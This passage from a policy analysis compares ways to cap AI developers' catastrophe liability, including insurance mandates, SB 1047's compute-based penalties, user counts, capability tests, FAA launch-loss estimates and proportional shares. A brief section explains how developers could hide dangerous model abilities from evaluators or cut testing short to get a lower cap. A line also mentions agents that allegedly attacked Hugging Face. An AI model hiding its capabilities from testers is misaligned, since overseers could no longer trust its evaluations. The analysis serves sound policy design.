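A cap could instead equal the insurance that the law requires a developer to carry. The SAFETY Act of 2002 sets caps this way for companies that sell approved anti-terrorism technology, such as bomb detectors. Under the text in govinfo's *Risk management*, the seller must carry as much liability insurance as the Secretary of Homeland Security certifies, and its liability for a terrorist attack is limited to that amount. According to FindLaw's copy, the government cannot require more insurance than insurers worldwide reasonably offer at prices that "will not unreasonably distort the sales price" of the technology.

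Like Trout's proposal, this approach would let victims recover more than a small developer owns. If the cap were $500 million, they could recover five times what C owns. An underwriter would also have to examine C before C released its model.

The drawback is that the cap depends on how much cover insurers will sell, which may fall as the danger rises. The other indexes track harm poorly, but this one can move in the opposite direction. If insurers fear a model or cannot understand it, they will offer less cover or charge more for it, and the SAFETY Act's formula would then lower the developer's cap. A developer could even benefit from telling insurers less about its models.

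Wildfire insurance shows how this could happen. For the year to June 2023, Southern California Edison had about $1 billion of wildfire cover, which cost about $450 million, including cover from its parent's own insurer. It then stopped buying commercial cover, and the CPUC now says the utilities effectively cannot get liability insurance. A cap based on the insurance available at reasonable prices would have collapsed after the fires showed how much harm power lines could do.

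CSIS recommends a federal scheme for AI modeled on the SAFETY Act. That precedent fits AI products that defend against attacks much better than it fits frontier models in general. The Act's purpose is to get products such as bomb detectors into wider use, and the threat of terrorism exists whether or not anyone sells them. A frontier developer's model may itself be the source of the danger, so a low cap would encourage the activity that creates the risk.

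Estimates of how much insurance a developer could buy vary widely. After talking to insurers, Trout thinks that a few of them might cover catastrophic AI risks up to a few hundred million dollars, but that coverage much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. Insurers offer much more for familiar risks. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, provide a few billion dollars of coverage. Some companies hold several policies, which Trout estimates can total at most $20 billion.

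Trout expects AI catastrophe cover to cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. With the 0.2% annual chance of a catastrophe assumed here, the insurer would expect to pay $600,000 a year in claims, so the price would be 30 to 50 times the expected loss. Insurers could be charging that much because they think the risk is much higher than 0.2%, or because they want extra compensation for being uncertain about it.

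High premiums do not necessarily encourage developers to take more care. Trout accepts that insurers may struggle to price a particular company's technical risk and may rely on crude measures, such as the scale of its operations. A developer could then lower its premium by reducing its operations, but not by making them safer. Insurers would have to encourage safety through the conditions of cover.

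Trout suggests requiring about $2 billion of cover or more, whatever the existing market offers, and pressing developers to form a mutual that could provide it. If they refused, the government could make insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association, a pool that regulators set up when ordinary insurers will not cover something. Setting the amount before organising the supply avoids the SAFETY Act's main flaw, which is that frightened insurers can lower the requirement by withdrawing.

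### What each index would reward

The table shows how much each developer would gain a year by halving its 0.2% risk, assuming that developers have insurance only if the rule requires it and that premiums match the risk exactly.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided, for comparison | $100 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| No cap | $100 million | $5 million | $100,000 |
| Fixed cap of $10 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $100,000 |
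| 10% of revenue | $6 million | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Half of net assets | $100 million | $2.5 million | $50,000 |
| $500 million cap, fully insured | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $20 billion cap, fully insured | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| $2 billion of insurance required, no cap | $100 million | $7 million | $2.1 million |

Without compulsory insurance, none of the caps gives any developer more reason to be careful than ordinary liability does. The revenue-indexed cap is the worst of them for B and C. A $500 million cap with compulsory insurance makes C's incentive to reduce its risk five times as strong, but it cuts B's by 90% and A's by 99.5%. Only the $20 billion insured cap gives B and C the full incentive, and it would require as much cover as Trout thinks any company can buy, for a risk that insurers barely cover now.

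The last rule in the table follows the German, Swiss and Japanese nuclear laws, which require insurance without capping liability. It would give B and C more reason to take care than ordinary law does, and A at least as much. Developers' remaining assets would still be at risk, as they are today, and developers would object to that.

C might not survive this rule. Cover of $2 billion would cost it $4 million a year at an accurate premium, a fifth of its revenue, and $120 million at Trout's lowest price. Trout suggests that if the mandate reached smaller developers, the required cover could depend on how active they are. That would make cover affordable for C, but it would also excuse C from insuring a model as dangerous as B's. C's model causes an average of $40 million of harm a year and earns $20 million, so C should not release it unless its users gain much more than they pay.

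## Tying an AI cap to hazard: compute, deployment and estimated loss

Revenue and assets measure a developer's wealth, which is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. Legislators could instead base a cap on a more direct measure of danger: the computing power used to develop a model, the number of people using it, its abilities in tests, or an expert estimate of the damage it might do. Caps for ships and aircraft already use rough measures of this kind, tonnage and take-off weight. A, B and C, the earlier examples, each have a 0.2% chance a year of a catastrophe, which would do $100 billion of harm in A's case and $20 billion in B's or C's.

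### Training compute

Models trained with more computing power ("compute") have generally been more capable, so regulators already use training compute to decide which models need extra rules. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

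California nearly used compute to set what a developer owes. The legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. A developer whose violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety could have owed a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for any later one. The maximum would have been $200 million and then $600 million for A, and $20 million and then $60 million for B.

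These limits applied only to penalties. The state's attorney general could also have sought damages and punitive damages, for which the bill set no limit.

The state can collect a penalty after a near miss, which is an advantage over damages for a catastrophe. B could also pay a $20 million penalty, but it could never pay for $20 billion of harm. If A faced a 5% chance each year of a first penalty, it would expect to pay $10 million a year. Avoiding that expense would be worth as much to A as halving its catastrophe risk under a $10 billion cap.

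The bill priced compute at average cloud market rates, so a company that owned its chips could not report an artificially low cost. Cloud companies would also have had to keep records of customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, which officials could have used to check companies' reports. The bill also dealt with the subsidiaries that undermine caps based on revenue or assets. If a group had purposely and unreasonably arranged its companies to avoid liability, and this would have frustrated the state's claim, the court would have had to hold them jointly liable.

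If a legislature used this index for a true cap, set at ten times the cost of training, the cap would be $20 billion for A, $2 billion for B and $300 million for C. B's cap would be about seven times C's, although their models are equally dangerous. That is still better than basing the cap on revenue or net assets, either of which would make B's cap 50 times C's.

The implicit tax is 0.2% × 10, or 2% of training spending for each year the risk lasts. Another $1 billion of training would cost A $20 million a year in expected liability, a hundred times the tax on $1 billion of sales under the revenue cap. If larger training runs create more danger, the tax falls on roughly the right activity. But it would also fall on computing power A used to train its model to behave safely. The tax would not affect C unless it had insurance, because C cannot pay $300 million anyway.

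### Why training cost is a weakening guide to danger

Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied only to the most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Company C develops such a model. Its $30 million training run would have been too cheap for the bill to cover, unless C had started from an already covered model.

Better methods keep lowering the cost of training a model to a given level of ability. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million. In September 2025 it reported in the journal *Nature* that turning V3 into R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model on mathematics and coding tests, had cost another $294,000. A cap of ten times the combined cost would have been about $59 million. These figures leave out earlier experiments, and a developer could also lower its cap by labelling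 much of its computing as research and only the last run as training.

Distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more capable one, takes even less compute. In January 2025 a group led by Niklas Muennighoff at Stanford trained an existing open model on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics. Developers can use the same method to pass on other skills, including dangerous ones.

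SB 1047 would have handled only part of this problem. The bill would have treated a slightly modified covered model as a derivative and kept the original developer responsible for it. But a distilled model is not a copy of its teacher, so the bill would have counted only the distilled model's own low training cost. A law could add the teacher's training cost, but the teacher may belong to a rival that never agreed to the distillation and will not disclose what it spent.

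Computing power can also make a model more capable after training. When Muennighoff's group made their model reason for longer, its score on a mathematics contest rose from 50% to 57% with no further training. Running many copies at once adds to the danger too, but a cap based on training cost would be the same for one agent as for the hundreds that allegedly attacked Hugging Face.

A cap based on training cost also falls with the price of computing, so if cloud prices halve, the cap for the same training run halves too. A legislature could avoid this by counting operations instead of dollars, but it would still have to raise the amount per operation as training methods improved. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update its compute threshold every year. But its $100 million cost threshold would have changed only with inflation, so the bill would not have covered even dangerous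 models once they could be trained for less.

### Users, queries and running agents

A cap could instead depend on how widely a model is used. The AI Act lists wide use among its signs of systemic risk, and presumes that a model has a large market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Like revenue, the number of users is a better guide to everyday harm than to catastrophes.

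Suppose each developer earns $100 a year per user, so that A has 600 million users, B has 10 million and C has 200,000. A cap of $50 per user would be $30 billion for A, $500 million for B and $10 million for C. The implicit tax of 10 cents per user each year would hardly slow growth. But B's cap is again 50 times C's, because a cap based on users gives much the same result as one based on revenue when developers charge similar prices.

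Counting users also misses several routes to a catastrophe:

- A developer may publish its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. People can then run it on their own computers, where nobody can count them.
- Thieves may steal a model. A nuclear operator is liable for harm that others cause if it failed to secure its plant, and Kierans and colleagues want AI developers to be responsible in a similar way. But a cap based on users would be no higher for a stolen model.
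- A model may do harm before its release. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up their own research, when there are no outside users to count.

The number of agents running at one time would be a better measure, because it could include agents used inside the company. If the cap rose by $1 million for each agent, running one more would add $2,000 a year to A's expected liability. This might discourage A from running thousands of unsupervised agents. But an agent that monitored others would raise the cap by as much as each agent it watched, so the law would need an exemption for monitoring. Developers could also reduce the count by giving each agent more work, so officials would do better to measure the agents' total computing power. But the developer holds those records, and outsiders would find them harder to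 verify than the number of paying customers.

### Measured capability

The most direct index of hazard would be what a model can do. For example, a law might set the cap at $20 billion for a model that can substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and at $1 billion for one that cannot. B and C would then have the same cap, however little C had spent on training.

A developer gains from a poor test result. If A's model has the dangerous ability, A's expected liability is 0.2% of $20 billion, or $40 million a year. Hiding the ability from the testers would cut that to $2 million, and removing it would cut it to zero if that ended the risk. Removing the ability would therefore save A only $2 million a year more than hiding it, and might cost far more.

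Testers often have to give a model better tools or train it further on the task to find out what it can do, so a developer could get a low score without lying by stopping this work early. It could also decline to run the test. A law could remove the gain from not testing by placing every model in the top category until its developer proved that it belonged in a lower one. Developers would then have even more reason to seek a low score, so the law would also need independent testers with full access to the model.

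Legislators would then have to agree on which capabilities matter. The AI Act's criteria include a model's autonomy and its capacity to learn new tasks, but Kierans and colleagues found it unclear what, apart from the model's size and number of business users, would lead the European Commission to decide that it had high-impact capabilities. A capability test also ignores safeguards, so it would treat a developer that screens its customers and guards its model's weights the same as one that has an equally capable model but does neither. Giving credit for such precautions requires an estimate of how much harm each developer is likely to cause.

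### How regulators estimate losses from rocket launches

American regulators make an estimate of this kind for every commercial space launch they license. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates the launch's maximum probable loss, the largest loss that it considers reasonably likely, and the company must insure that amount. The FAA's method, as the FAA (2021) described it to Congress, has several steps:

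1. A computer simulates thousands of accidents, covering the different moments at which the rocket could fail and the ways it could then behave.
2. For each accident, the program predicts where every piece of debris lands and how many people it kills or seriously injures. Each accident also has an estimated probability.
3. The FAA adds up the results to find the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on.
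4. It finds the largest number of casualties whose probability is still above a set threshold, and values each casualty at $3 million. It estimates damage to buildings in a similar way.

eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* sets the probability threshold for harm to third parties at one in ten million. The table applies this threshold to an invented launch, leaving out property damage.

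| Casualties | Chance per launch | Value at $3 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 500,000 | $3 million |
| 10 or more | 1 in 1 million | $30 million |
| 35 or more | 1 in 10 million | $105 million |
| 200 or more | 1 in 100 million | $600 million |

The company would have to insure $105 million. An accident with 200 casualties is possible, but the FAA leaves it out of its estimate as too unlikely. The FAA warns on its *Financial Responsibility* page that the maximum probable loss "is NOT the maximum possible loss".

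The law's $500 million ceiling on this insurance drops if the world market offers less at a reasonable cost. Loss estimates are often around $100 million, according to *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), a report by the Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, an industry group that advised the FAA. For SpaceX's Starship, the requirement grew with the danger. Business Insurance's *SpaceX insurance skyrockets* reports that test flights of an early prototype needed $198 million of cover, with $300 million for work before launch. The first flight of the complete rocket needed at least $500 million, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA clears SpaceX to launch world's largest rocket*.

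If claims exceed the insurance, the federal government may pay up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 prices, which was about $3 billion by 2016. *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, PolicyRisk's copy of the statute, shows that Congress must first approve the money and that the government will not cover wilful misconduct. The company is liable again for claims above the government's limit. The maximum probable loss therefore sets how much insurance a launch company buys, but does not cap its liability.

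Congress had a particular reason to share these losses in 1988. Treaties make the United States liable for damage its launches cause in other countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). The United States has no such obligation for AI models.

This system rewards companies for limiting the harm an accident could do. If the company in the table chose a flight path over fewer people, and the one-in-ten-million accident then caused 15 casualties instead of 35, its required insurance would fall from $105 million to $45 million. Launch companies seem to respond to this incentive. The committee wanted the FAA to reveal more of its method so that companies could consider the estimate when designing rockets and choosing launch sites.

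But once the chance of a terrible accident falls below the threshold of one in ten million, the accident drops out of the loss estimate, and the company saves nothing more on insurance by reducing that chance further.

The rules for launch policies also limit what insurers can do to encourage care. A policy must pay from the first dollar of loss, and the company may have a deductible only if it has set aside the money to cover it. The insurer must pay even if the company broke the policy's terms. This protects victims, but it means the insurer cannot enforce those terms by threatening to refuse a claim.

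The threshold was a political choice. The FAA explained in 1996 that a launch from a federal site should have no more than about a one-in-a-million chance of injuring any bystander. If the threshold had been set at one in a million, the maximum probable loss would have been zero and nobody would have needed insurance, which the FAA did not think Congress had intended. It chose one in ten million because that produced a "reasonable and measurable" requirement.

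In August 2026 the threshold was still one in ten million, but the industry committee wants to raise it to one in a million, which would cut the insurance in the table to $30 million. The committee also wants to keep the value of a casualty at $3 million, a figure the FAA has used since its first launch licence in 1988. Researchers hired by the FAA had suggested roughly doubling that figure. Congress's auditors complained that the FAA had adopted a new way of estimating losses without reconsidering the thresholds that divide those losses between companies and the government (GAO, 2018).

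### Who could estimate the loss from an AI model

An AI law could use the maximum probable loss as a true cap. Suppose a regulator estimates it at $30 billion for A and $10 billion each for B and C. These figures are well below the harm a catastrophe from each would cause, because the regulator wrongly thinks the worst outcomes are too unlikely to count. Even so, B and C have the same cap, and A's is higher because its model could do more harm.

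Unlike a fixed cap, this cap can give developers a reason to limit the size of a disaster. Suppose B must insure the whole $10 billion at an accurate premium of $20 million a year. It then finds a way to shut its agents down quickly, which reduces the harm in a catastrophe from $20 billion to $12 billion. If the regulator lowers its estimate in proportion, to $6 billion, B's premium falls by $8 million a year. Under a fixed cap of $10 billion, B would save nothing, because $12 billion of harm would still exceed the cap.

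B would save the same $8 million if a consultant persuaded the regulator to accept a lower estimate, but the public would gain nothing. How well the index works therefore depends on how good the estimator is.

Launch regulators have large advantages because they know how heavy the rocket is, where it will fly and how many people live below. Even so, they cannot confirm their estimates of rare accidents from experience. The committee points out that about 1,000 American launches since 1986 have injured no bystanders. If one launch in 1,000 injured a bystander on average, there would still be a 37% chance of a record that clean, so the record provides almost no evidence about risks of one in ten million. The estimates deserve some trust because engineers can test the parts of the calculation, such as how a rocket breaks up.

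For AI, even the individual parts of a risk estimate are uncertain. A disaster may depend on a criminal's decisions, or on how an agent behaves in an untested situation. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that the probability and severity of AI risks are indeterminate, meaning nobody has a sound basis for putting numbers on them. If that is right, a precise-looking cap would rest on guesswork, and each developer would hire experts to argue for a more favourable figure.

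None of the obvious candidates to estimate the loss is satisfactory. Developers know their models best but gain from a low figure. Insurers would lose money by guessing too low, but they struggle to evaluate the models. A government agency would be more neutral, but it would need staff and time. The FAA, for example, began studying its current method in 2003 and adopted it in 2015. By the committee's account, only a small group at the agency can run the calculations properly. If an AI agency also took 12 years to develop a method, the models it set out to assess would be out of use by the time it finished.

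Insurers may also refuse to cover a risk, whatever the estimated loss. Space insurance policies normally exclude nuclear material, so a company launching a nuclear-powered spacecraft cannot buy the cover the estimate calls for. The committee wants the government to pay such claims from the first dollar. Insurers are now adding exclusions for AI, and a law that relied on estimated losses could lead developers to ask the government to do the same for them.

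Rough estimates would be more useful for dividing costs than for setting a cap. Suppose the three developers had to share a $20 billion compensation pool in proportion to their estimated losses. With estimates of $30 billion, $10 billion and $10 billion, A would owe $12 billion and B and C $4 billion each. The shares would be the same if every estimate were ten times too low. C could not pay $4 billion without insurance, but the division would give each developer a reason to become safer than the others.

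### A share of the harm instead of a ceiling

Legislators could avoid choosing an index by adopting proportional liability, under which the liable firm pays a fixed share of all harm. Heyes and Liston-Heyes discussed this approach for nuclear power. The table compares a 30% share with a $15 billion cap.

| Harm | Developer owes under the cap | Developer owes under the share |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0.3 billion |
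| $15 billion | $15 billion | $4.5 billion |
| $25 billion | $15 billion | $7.5 billion |
| $50 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| $100 billion | $15 billion | $30 billion |

A $50 billion accident costs the developer $15 billion whether its liability is capped at $15 billion or set at 30% of the harm. If the developer halves the harm by acting quickly, it saves $7.5 billion under the 30% share and nothing under the cap. This matters for AI because a developer may be able to limit the damage after an accident begins, for example by shutting agents down or warning the people they are attacking.

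The share works less well than the cap for smaller accidents. A developer that causes $1 billion of harm pays for all of it under the cap but only $300 million under the share, so it has less reason to prevent such accidents and its victims lose more. A combined rule would largely solve this problem. If the developer paid for the first $5 billion in full and for 22% of the rest, a $50 billion accident would cost it $14.9 billion. Halving the harm would still save it about $5.5 billion.

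Courts would have to measure the harm after an accident, but nobody would have to predict it. The developer also could not reduce its share by moving revenue or training a cheaper model. It could still move its assets out of claimants' reach, as it can under any rule that does not require insurance.

Developers and their lenders would object that a share of the loss has no upper limit. At 30%, a $1 trillion catastrophe would cost A $300 billion, more than its net assets. If they will not invest without knowing the most they could lose, this kind of cap will not persuade them.

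A share also gives developers with few assets little incentive to reduce harm. C would owe $6 billion for its catastrophe but could pay only $100 million, so it would gain nothing by halving the harm. B, with $5 billion, could not pay all of its $6 billion either. Both would need compulsory insurance for the share to give them the intended incentive.

The last table compares the indexes based on money with those based on hazard. It shows what each developer would owe for its catastrophe if it had enough money or insurance to pay, and what it could do to owe less.

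| Basis of liability | A | B | C | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full harm, for comparison | $100 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | Preventing accidents and limiting their damage |
| Fixed sum | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | Lobbying whenever legislators revise the sum |
| 10% of revenue | $6 billion | $100 million | $2 million | Booking sales in another company |
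| Half of net assets | $100 billion | $2.5 billion | $50 million | Using poor subsidiaries, paying dividends, borrowing |
| Share of market value | Varies | Varies | Varies | Little before an accident; delay afterwards, if the law uses the latest price |
| Available insurance | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | Keeping insurers uncertain about the risk |
| Ten times training cost | $20 billion | $2 billion | $300 million | Distillation, cheaper training, more computing at run time |
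| $50 per user | $30 billion | $500 million | $10 million | Internal use, publishing weights |
| Measured capability | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | Removing dangerous abilities, or hiding them |
| Maximum probable loss | $30 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | Safety measures the estimator recognises, and arguing for a lower estimate |
| 30% of the harm | $30 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion | Preventing accidents and limiting their damage, at 30 cents per dollar of harm avoided |
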